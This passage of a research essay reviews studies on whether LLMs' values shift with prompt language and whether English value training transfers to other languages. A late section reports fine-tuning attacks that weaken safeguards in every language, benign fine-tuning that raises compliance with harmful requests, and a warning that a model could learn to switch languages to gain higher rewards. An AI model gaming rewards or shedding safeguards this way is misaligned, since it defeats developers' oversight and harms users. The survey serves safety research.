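People's moral judgments can also depend on language. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 725 native speakers of Spanish or English whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five people. When asked in their native language, 18% said yes, compared with 44% when asked in a foreign language. The language made no difference when they could instead save the five by pulling a switch that diverted the train towards one person (81% and 80% said yes).

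Spanish speakers were more willing to push the man when they read the dilemma in English, and so were English speakers when they read it in Spanish, so the effect doesn't come from the culture of either language. Costa and colleagues attribute it to the weaker emotions that a foreign language arouses. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern but no sign that weaker emotions caused it. They propose that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language.

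The effect may also be smaller than the original figures suggest. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found a very small effect, and only in dilemmas with direct contact, such as the footbridge. In *Meanness Trumps Language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) found no effect among 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish well from an early age.

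Li and colleagues mention the parallel and call it imperfect, and it fails in at least two ways. The human effect appears in a particular kind of dilemma, whereas Ernie became more lenient across hundreds of everyday conflicts. More importantly, the human effect depends on which language is foreign to the speaker. If Chinese is the native language of models made in China, they should shift in the opposite direction from Western ones. But on the Reddit dilemmas, Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek were all more lenient when everything was in Chinese than when everything was in English, and only GLM was harsher.

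This isn't conclusive, because a Chinese developer may still train its models largely on English text. A closer counterpart to the experiment with Spanish and English speakers would compare two models trained identically, except that one was trained mostly on English text and the other mostly on Chinese. If each gave more lenient answers in its weaker language, models would have something like a foreign-language effect. If both gave more lenient answers in Chinese, the cause would be Chinese text itself.

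## Is it the language or the culture associated with it that shifts a model's values?

When Li and his co-authors told Ernie to think as a native Chinese speaker, they gave it a person to imitate as well as a language to use. Similarly, an ordinary question in Korean gives a model a clue about the user's culture, because most people who write Korean live in Korea. Suppose a user asks in Korean whether to turn down a job abroad to look after ageing parents, and the model puts more weight on family duty than it would in English. The Korean text may have shifted the model's values directly, which would mean that its values and language are not separate. Or the model may have inferred that the user is Korean and adapted its advice, as a human adviser might, while applying the same principle in both languages, such as respect for the user's way of life.

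### Separating the language from the user

Let $Y(l, c)$ be how individualist the model's advice is when a user from country $c$ writes in language $l$. In the simplest case,

$$Y(l, c) = b + \lambda_l + \kappa_c,$$

where $b$ is a baseline, $\lambda_l$ is an offset that comes from the language itself and $\kappa_c$ is the model's adjustment for the country. If the user doesn't mention a country, the model can only guess it from the language:

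$$Y(l) = b + \lambda_l + \sum_c P(c \mid l)\,\kappa_c.$$

Suppose both language offsets are zero, and the model lowers the score by 0.5 for Koreans and not at all for anyone else. If it assigns a 90% probability to someone writing in Korean being Korean, its advice in Korean will score 0.45 lower than its advice to an American in English, entirely because of that inference about who is writing.

If a prompt states the user's country, the model doesn't have to guess it from the language. Comparing responses to "I am from Korea" in Korean and in English then isolates the effect of language, and comparing responses to "I am from Korea" and "I am from the US", both in English, isolates the effect of country. Most of the surveys and dilemmas discussed so far change the language without stating a country, so they measure the two effects together.

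Even these comparisons have confounds. An American who writes in Korean may have Korean parents, so a model could reasonably still infer some Korean cultural background. A model may also know more about Korea when it reads Korean, which would look like an effect of language on values.

### What happens when the user names a country

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the user's own language, with or without a sentence like "I am from India". Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

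Naming a country made all three models' advice more collectivist. With the country held constant, writing in the user's language instead of English lowered Claude's score by 0.14 points, raised Gemini's by 0.14 and raised GPT-5.4's by 0.09. The GPT-5.4 shift could be chance. The other two are also uncertain, because Claude's p-value of 0.017 is right at the cut-off corrected for testing three models, and Gemini's 0.034 misses it. If these two shifts are real, their opposite signs suggest that using a user's language doesn't move every model's values in the same direction.

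A model that adapts to a user's country can also be adapting to a stereotype of it. Respondents in Japan gave the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries, yet all three models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than those answers would predict.

Luther and Brown (2025) found a less tidy pattern in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*. They gave six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek a survey by Geert Hofstede, which places countries on six dimensions such as individualism. The models answered in English or Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or none. These are the distances between their answers and each country's real results, added up over all six models:

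| Prompt language | To China, no persona | To China, Chinese persona | To the US, no persona | To the US, American persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,350 | 948 | 655 | 682 |
| Chinese | 1,145 | 1,059 | 868 | 855 |

Without a persona, switching from English to Chinese brought the answers 205 points closer to China. With a Chinese persona, the same switch moved them 111 points further away. An offset that pulled answers towards Chinese values would have brought them closer both times, so the shift without a persona looks more like a guess about the user. But with an American persona, answers in Chinese were still 173 points further from the US than answers in English, so that persona did not cancel the effect of the language.

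A simple explanation for both results is that the models follow personas less well in Chinese. The Chinese persona reduced the distance to China by 402 points in English but only 86 in Chinese. If this explanation is right, the language affects how strongly a model adapts to a country, and the effects of language and persona can't simply be added. The survey asked what "the average person" feels, so the answers may reflect the models' beliefs about people more than their own values.

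Language alone is often a weak cue to culture. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compares answers from a system called JEV with and without Saudi and American personas, in Arabic and English. Without a persona, the answers were closer to those given with American personas than with Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and set-up. The exception was a question in Arabic about an unspecified third person, where the answers fell midway between the two.

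The language of a story may also be a clue to where it takes place. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, how acceptable it is to do things like bribe officials or evade taxes. People may judge a bribe less harshly where officials won't issue permits without one. When the story didn't describe the state of the institutions, the models' ratings differed more between languages than they did for control stories about friends and family. When it did, the difference from the controls was no longer significant.

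Powdthavee suggests that languages carry traces of their speakers' experience with institutions, and that safety training suppresses these traces when a prompt explicitly mentions something like corruption. The models may also just be filling in a missing setting, which they would do less when the story supplies one. The evidence for either explanation is weak. The main preregistered test, which directly compared open and explicit stories, was not significant ($p = 0.086$). Differences between languages matched real differences in institutions only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese.

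### Paths through the model

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the same two comparisons inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model without assistant training. They turned 50 questions about everyday culture into unfinished statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", and wrote each one for seven countries and in seven languages. They counted British and American English as separate languages, and did the same with the Spanish of Spain and Mexico and the Korean of South and North Korea.

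For each statement, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They measured the overlap between two such paths as

$$J = \frac{\sum_e \min(w_e, w'_e)}{\sum_e \max(w_e, w'_e)},$$

where $w_e$ and $w'_e$ are the shares of the total influence that connection $e$ carries in each path. Identical paths score 1.

The overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03 when the language changed and the country stayed the same, but 0.04 to 0.60 when the country changed and the language stayed the same. For example, the overlap was 0.02 between statements about the US in English and in Chinese, and 0.19 between English statements about the US and about China. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model stores its cultural understanding mainly in paths that depend on the language.

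The comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect for language than for culture, because two English statements may differ only in the name of the country, while translation into Chinese replaces every word. Unrelated statements in the same language would have been a useful baseline. The measure is also strict, because it counts a connection as shared only if the features at both ends are shared. If two runs shared 30% of their features and connections formed at random, they would share only about 9% of their connections. Very low overlap is therefore compatible with the shared features that Anthropic's researchers found in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

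Countries that share a language should help to separate language from culture:

| Pair | Same country, the pair's two varieties of the language | The pair's two countries, same language |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.27 to 0.59 |
| Spain and Mexico | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| South and North Korea | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.57 |

Statements about South Korea and North Korea had an overlap of 0.44 to 0.57 in English, Spanish and Chinese, but only 0.10 in South Korean and 0.04 in North Korean. The Korean figures vary widely for other pairs too. Statements about Spain and Mexico had an overlap of 0.41 in South Korean and 0.05 in North Korean, and no cultural difference between the Koreas explains why. The low overlap for the Korean pair therefore may not mean that the model distinguishes the two societies more sharply in Korean, and Cho and colleagues leave the cause open.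 The pair does show that a shared language doesn't guarantee similar paths.

These statements test facts, and the language of a question can affect which facts a model retrieves. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models everyday questions that named the country. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. Persian gave no advantage on questions about Iran. Since the questions named the country, the language must have helped in some way other than identifying it, probably by giving the models better access to what they had learned from text in that language. A model with the same values in Korean and English might therefore give a Korean user different advice in each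 language, because it recalls more about Korean families in Korean.

### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call this the explicit–implicit localization gap. They asked seven models questions such as which of two names, one American and one local, was likelier. Most models scored at least 10 percentage points higher when prompted in English with the user's location than when prompted in the local language without it. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or city, closed much of the gap.

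Activation patching in Gemma 2 9B suggests that the prompt's language and an explicit statement of the country affect answers in the same part of the model. The researchers copied hidden states from a prompt in the local language into an English one, or from a prompt that stated the country into one that didn't. Both made local answers more likely when the researchers copied states between about layers 23 and 30, though language alone had a weaker effect. We would expect this if the model used the language as a weak clue to the user's culture, but two different mechanisms could also operate in the same layers.

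Veselovsky and colleagues then subtracted the hidden states for prompts without a country from those for prompts with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The resulting vectors made answers more local, and vectors from English prompts also worked in other languages. To test whether one vector could serve every culture, they averaged the vectors for all cultures except the one they were testing. These are the percentages of answers that fitted the local culture:

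| Culture | No steering | Average of other cultures' vectors | Its own vector | Country stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

The averaged vector makes answers to Russian prompts more Russian, even though it contains nothing taken from Russian prompts. It may represent an instruction like "answer for the place where people speak this language". But every question had one American and one local option, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that the vector may simply favour whichever answer is not American. They did find a similar improvement with options from several cultures.

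That check doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation. Suppose a model picks the American option 40% of the time, the correct local option 30%, and two other foreign options 15% each. A vector that only suppressed the American option would raise the local share to 30/60, or 50%, even if it carried no information about which culture was correct. A better test would check whether the other foreign options lose share to the local one.

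Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, examined what such cultural knowledge consists of. They ran about 4,300 statements about 22 countries and regions through three models and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that best indicated the country. In Gemma 2 9B, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and a feature for tea was active for 18 of the 22. Features in the early layers mostly responded to words such as "Indian", while those in later layers responded to cuisine, institutions and geopolitics. A separate probe identified the country with an F1 score of 53%, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

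When a prompt didn't mention a country, 60% of the stories Gemma wrote were closest to the features for the US or the UK. Steering with another country's features made the stories more local. When two language models compared this method with naming the country in the prompt, steering won 48% of the comparisons and lost 24%, and the rest were ties. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than naming the country, but combining the two did better. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the model needs the country's name to identify the culture before steering can amplify it.

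This shows that a model can hold separate, adjustable information about many cultures. But the features concern olives, tea and institutions rather than values, and a model can write a convincing story about an Egyptian family even if its own answers about divorce don't match the family's views.

### Values that move together

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) studied values more directly in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They used the two axes of the World Values Survey's cultural map. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression. They wrote 600 dilemmas in English, including one about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and used half of them to build steering vectors for three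 models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with the entanglement ratio,

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|},$$

which is 0 if only the intended axis changes. It averaged 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. Adding a detailed description of a country's values to the prompt reduced it to 0.53 in Llama but changed it little in the other two.

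The axes are also linked in people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this. But the link seems stronger in the models. If the axes have the same spread, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.474 units higher on the other, well below the 0.72 to 0.81 in the models. Some of the difference could come from the survey items behind the dilemmas. One axis includes attitudes to homosexuality and the other attitudes to abortion, so a vector for general social liberalism would move a model along both.

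The experiment used only English, but it suggests a way to tell when a model is guessing who the user is. If a Korean prompt makes a model assume the user is Korean, many of its values should shift together, roughly matching the differences between Koreans' and Americans' survey answers. A shift in only one value would not produce that pattern.

### Do answers in a language match its speakers?

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with those of real populations on 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The questions ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The model answered in the languages each country's respondents had used, without being told the country.

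The model's answers varied between languages, but this variation did not reproduce the moral differences between populations. The answers matched survey answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries and the rest of the world was also smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys.

The pattern depended on the topic. The model condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes in almost every language, more strictly than most populations do. On personal and bioethical questions, such as divorce and abortion, its answers shifted toward the WEIRD range. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do. So the model neither simply adopted the values of each language's speakers nor gave the same answers in every language.

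Some of the lost diversity comes from the study's design. Egypt and Iraq get identical answers because both surveys were entirely in Arabic. Kenya's survey was 86% in English and the US survey 98%, so the model's answers for the two countries are bound to be similar. Vicario and colleagues show how the model answers users who write in their own language and reveal nothing else about themselves, but not how it would answer if the prompt also named their country.

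A model might also fail to match a population because it doesn't know what people there think. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested that knowledge directly by asking GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday situations. A model could estimate these ratings perfectly without sharing any of the norms.

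The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, though it was higher for kissing and flirting. Using the local language instead of English removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation. But when the researchers combined four societies with four languages, the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models.

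Because of these gaps in knowledge, a model's answers would differ less between countries than people's do, even if it identified every user's country correctly and followed local norms as it understood them. The compression Vicario and colleagues found could therefore arise without any preference for Western values, although they tested an older model on different questions.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are the cleanest comparison of two countries that share a language, because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' norms in English or Arabic, even though the prompts named the country.

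## Does training values in one language change them in the others?

When a model answers differently in Korean and English, its values may differ between the two languages, or it may only be assuming that the user is Korean. A training experiment can avoid this ambiguity. Suppose a developer asks a model questions in Korean, trains it on English text to put more weight on individual choice, and then asks the same questions again. The model presumably makes the same assumption about the user both times, so that assumption wouldn't explain a change in its answers. If the Korean answers shift along with the English ones, the model must use some of the same machinery to produce answers in both languages.

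This is also the most direct test of whether developers can align a model once, rather than separately in each language. Developers who train a model's values on English data and release it worldwide rely on the change carrying over to every other language.

### Two hypotheses that predict the same answers

The most careful experiment of this kind is *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, by Weeber, Ceron and Padó. They made 15 models agree or disagree with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match European voters with parties. To make sure the answers didn't depend on the wording, they used 12 versions of the prompt and six versions of each statement, including its negation, and sampled 30 answers to each combination. This produced 516,240 answers per model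 in each language.

Only six models, among them Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, passed at least half of the robustness tests on average. Their opinions were mostly left-leaning and differed far more between models than between languages. Averaged over all topics, answers in the other languages did not differ significantly from those in English, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more.

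This agreement before training could mean that the model has one set of opinions that it expresses in every language. It could also mean that the model has a separate set for each language, and that the sets agree by chance or because its developers trained them all in the same way. Disagreement would have been inconclusive too, because an offset can produce different answers even when languages share a direction, though Weeber and colleagues would have counted it as evidence for separate opinions.

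The hypotheses predict different effects from training in English. If the model's opinions are shared across languages, they should change in all five. If they are separate for each language, only the opinions it expresses in English should change.

### Training on English party manifestos

The researchers sampled 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos written in English in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. They asked the model whether it agreed with each statement, presenting the two answer options in both orders. To push the model to the left, they marked agreement with left-wing statements and disagreement with right-wing ones as the better answers. To push it to the right, they did the reverse. "Agree" was the better answer half the time, so the model couldn't do well just by agreeing more often.

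They trained the models with DPO. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_+$ and a worse answer $y_-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the model's probabilities before training, $\pi$ gives them now, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training discourages large changes. Every $x$ and $y$ here is in English.

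Phi 3.5, a small model from Microsoft, and Llama 3.1 8B both moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues in all five languages. The shifts to the right were larger because the models had started on the left. The paper plots the shifts but has no table of their size in each language. After training, Phi's opinions didn't differ significantly between languages on any issue. Llama's differed significantly on the welfare state after training to the right, with a smaller, non-significant difference on financial policy.

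This is strong evidence against the models having fully separate opinions in each language. As with steering, general damage to the models can't explain shifts in both directions. The claim that the shifts were uniform across languages is weaker, because it rests on tests that failed to find differences. Each policy issue covers only 16 to 55 statements, so the tests could have missed a moderate difference between languages.

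Training also made more answers unusable outside English. These are the percentages that clearly expressed agreement or disagreement:

| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 96.3 |
| German | 95.5 | 89.7 |
| Spanish | 97.8 | 87.0 |
| French | 98.1 | 86.5 |
| Italian | 97.8 | 90.7 |

The first column averages all six robust models, while the second averages only the trained versions of two, so part of the drop may come from the choice of models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the trained models may sometimes have answered in English. If so, the training transferred a preference for English as well as political views.

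The training prompts also used the same templates as the test. To check that the models had learned more than how to fill in a questionnaire, the researchers asked them to write short opinionated statements on topics such as privatisation or police powers. Models trained to the left wrote the most left-leaning texts and models trained to the right the least, but nearly all still leaned left. The results for each model are combined across languages, so they don't show whether free writing shifted equally in every language.

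Ordinary preference training may shift political opinions much less. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that an earlier stage of training set a model's stance on topics such as abortion, and that training on two popular preference datasets then barely changed it. The manifesto experiment shows how opinions spread between languages when the training data targets them, which most preference data does not.

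### The same neurons in 17 languages

Two years earlier, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, had already found that English-only DPO can change a model's behaviour in other languages. (This is not the team behind the paternity test.) They trained six models on about 25,000 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. Then they gave the models prompts likely to elicit abuse in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. This is how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, in percent:

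| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained all the weights of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the weights in the others. Fluency fell somewhat in every model.

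To explain the transfer, the team looked at the neurons in mGPT. The part of each layer that contains them adds

$$\sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

to the hidden state $x$. The vector $k_j$ determines what neuron $j$ responds to, $v_j$ is what it adds when active, and $g$ turns the match between $k_j$ and $x$ into an activation. With a probe trained on English comments, the researchers found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that added toxic content and were active on the English prompts.

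Both halves of these neurons were multilingual. A single $v_j$ could promote words with similar meanings in several languages, such as the English and Russian words for "propaganda", and toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons. Suppressing all 36 lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO had also lowered the neurons' activation in every language.

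This also suggests that transfer should fail in languages whose hidden states differ too much from those of English, because the neurons that English prompts activate would not respond. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using hidden states alone. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching worked better, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in the Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's training data of all the languages tested.

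Avoiding toxicity is a shallow value, however. In one example, the trained model continued a violent threat in Spanish by turning it into a quotation in a news report. Avoiding abuse this way may require little more than suppressing some words and imitating news writing. That it transfers easily doesn't mean a concern for fairness would.

### Less toxic, but no longer in German

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, extended the experiment to stereotypes and examined the side effects more closely. They measured bias partly by comparing pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and counting how often the model assigned the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50%.

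In nearly all cases, supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 English sentences designed to counter bias also reduced bias in other languages. DPO on 1,100 pairs of English answers did so reliably only in the two Aya models. However, DPO reduced toxicity in every model, while supervised fine-tuning on harmless text increased it.

Whenever the improvement carried over to other languages, some aspect of the models' writing in those languages got worse. In one case, Llama 3.1's continuation of a German prompt was no longer abusive, but it contained no German. The Aya models became less toxic while still answering in the right language, so switching to English can't explain the whole effect.

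The amount of web text in a language predicted the reduction in toxicity moderately well for every model except the Aya ones. Similarity to English in the hidden states, a strong predictor for mGPT, was useful only for Gemma 2 9B and its base version. The mechanism found in mGPT may still operate in the other models, but similarity to English doesn't generalise well as a predictor of transfer. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend training against bias and toxicity in the language people will use, especially if it has little training data.

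### Compassion in Arabic, Hindi and Thai

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) provide evidence on moral values in non-Western languages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been further trained on synthetic text about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on ordinary English requests with helpful answers, and another on English programming tasks.

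Helpfulness training reduced the model's compassion score from 60.2% to 35.7% on English questions and from 38.6% to 22.9% on questions in other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Thai. The score fell by about two-fifths in both cases. The copy trained on programming scored higher than the other copy by 32 points in English and 26 points in the other languages. Such similar effects across such different languages suggest that the languages share much of what the training changed.

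But the helpfulness-trained model doesn't always answer in the language of the question. In a second test, of general moral reasoning, it answered Hindi prompts in Hindi only 23% of the time. If it did the same with the questions about animals, the result is partly an effect on English answers to questions in other languages.

Seawell and colleagues also report that the effect on general moral reasoning did not transfer. The programming copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the two copies were level when the test included Malay and Hindi. However, the published figures are inconsistent. Each of the three languages has 67 questions, and the programming copy trailed by 0.8 points in Malay and 5.3 in Hindi. It should have led by about 6.5 points overall if it led by 25.5 in English, but it trailed by 1.1. Its English lead in the multilingual run must have been only about 3 points, so the contrast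 with compassion is doubtful.

### Training in languages other than English

All these experiments trained models in English, so they can't show whether English has a special role or whether training in any language would change values in the others. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained small mT5 models on Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian texts, including the Bible and the Quran, then tested the models in 13 languages on 237 questions based on the World Values Survey.

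Training on 2,000 sentences of religious text changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending mostly on the test language. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. The researchers speculate that the model stores cultural values separately for each language, since training should have affected a shared store more uniformly across test languages.

That doesn't follow, because even a change shared by all the languages would switch only the answers that were already close to switching, and these can differ between languages. Separate storage is also hard to reconcile with another of their findings. Training on one language made the model's value profiles in all the test languages more alike, while training on all four preserved more of the differences found between real populations. Choenni and her co-authors suggest that multilingual text preserves several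 cultural perspectives, whereas text in a single language shifts all the profiles in the same direction.

It is also unclear whether the models learned values from these texts. When two training languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the sentences that most influenced it were translations of each other. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the texts may not be the main cause. The study is therefore better evidence of how training disturbs a small model's answers than of how values spread between languages.

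Newer studies have trained larger models on specific tasks in one language at a time. *MET* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on moral reasoning in six languages. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which share a word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. The effects between Chinese and Korean, whose cultures are closer, were smaller, at +0.8 and −0.4 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that transfer depends more on similar grammar or script than on a shared culture.

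*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in each of eleven languages. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other language except Chinese. The study concerns skills rather than values, but it counts against the idea that only training in English can affect a model's other languages.

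### Reward models across languages

Many developers use human preferences to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to get high scores. If one reward model worked in every language, developers would need to collect preferences only once.

Training values in one language does change them in others to some extent. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model from one language to train a language model in another, for summarisation and dialogue. People preferred the results to those of the model without this training, and sometimes the reward model from the other language did better than one trained in the target language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that English preferences transfer so well to other languages that it calls them a lingua franca. But *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models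 trained only on English did best on an English test and fell behind on multilingual ones.

DPO also produces a reward model of sorts, because the ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ shows how much more the trained model favours an answer than it did before. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses this ratio from an English-trained Llama 3 8B to rank answers in other languages, then trains the model on the rankings. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, in percent, adjusted for length:

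| Language | Before DPO | After English DPO | After one round with the reused reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0 | 17.2 | 20.5 |
| Spanish | 6.3 | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 4.0 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| German | 3.7 | 10.2 | 14.5 |
| French | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 |

English DPO improved answers in every language, and the preferences learned from it were good enough to guide further training in the other four languages. The test measures general answer quality, not which values the answers express.

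A reward model that ranks answers correctly in every language can still give higher scores in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators, four of them reward models, the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The evaluators' accuracy at picking the better of two answers was often above 90%, but they gave higher scores in languages with less training data. With one cut-off score for all languages, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

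For example, one reward model scored two answers to the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" in English and Ukrainian. In both languages, it gave a higher score to the answer that challenged the premise. But the other answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cut-off only in Ukrainian.

The same offset appears in the system used to train the values. It does little harm when training compares two answers in the same language, because both scores shift together. It matters when a developer filters answers with a fixed cut-off, or when a model can choose its output language during reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model might then learn to switch languages to get higher rewards.

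### Damage spreads too

If languages share a safeguard, training that weakens it in one language should weaken it in the others. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) confirms this for Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a small amount of harmful data in one language made both models much less safe in every language tested, though both could still answer ordinary questions in several languages. Like the evidence from refusal directions, this suggests that languages share at least part of the safeguard.

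Harmless data has less predictable effects. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 innocuous questions and answers into eight languages and used them to train small models, one language at a time. They then counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model complied with, both in English and in its training language. These are the percentages for two of the models:

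| Model | Training language | English requests, before → after | Requests in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |

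Training in Hindi made Llama comply with more requests in English but fewer in Hindi. In the larger Gemma 3 4B, training in languages other than English generally reduced compliance in English, but training in Portuguese quadrupled compliance with Portuguese requests. A developer who tested only in English would have missed that increase.

These results are compatible with a shared refusal mechanism. The training data had nothing to do with refusal, so any change in refusal was a side effect, which could include a different offset for each language. Hawkins and colleagues found that a larger change in the direction separating harmful from harmless requests didn't reliably mean a larger change in behaviour. In five of the six models, training in English changed this direction the most but often changed compliance the least. All six models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones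 may be more stable.

### Where transfer weakens

In most of these studies, transfer is weakest for languages with little training data. Reinforcement learning in other languages helped Swahili and Telugu less than it helped better-resourced languages, and both gained more from training data in their own language. For safety, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* offers a possible reason. Harmful prompts in these languages are only weakly connected to the representation of harm that the model uses in English, even when the prompts are adapted to the local culture rather than translated literally. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

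Even a weak connection between languages can be useful. *Who Bridges Safety?* aimed its training directly at the pathways that languages share for safety. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of attacks in less-resourced languages from 49.5% to 10.8% in one model and from 37.8% to 5.7% in the other. The targeted training also did better than standard preference training, so ordinary training may not make full use of what the languages already share.

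The political experiment avoids nearly all of these difficulties. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian use the same alphabet, belong to two neighbouring branches of one language family and have plenty of training data. German, French, Spanish and Italian were also among the seven languages in which English training reduced mGPT's toxicity most. We would expect uniform transfer among these five languages even if transfer to Korean or Swahili were poor.

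Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a narrow set of languages, which they did partly because their statements concern European politics. They still expect that a language with less training data would probably behave like English. The results on toxicity and refusal suggest otherwise, though political opinions may transfer better than refusals do. Translating the questionnaire would not be enough to test this, because a stance on "liberal economic policy" may not mark someone as left or right in a country with different parties.

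The opinions expressed in the five languages were also nearly the same before the English training, so the experiment can't show what that training does when opinions differ between languages at the start.

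## When is aligning once enough, and when does a language need its own work?

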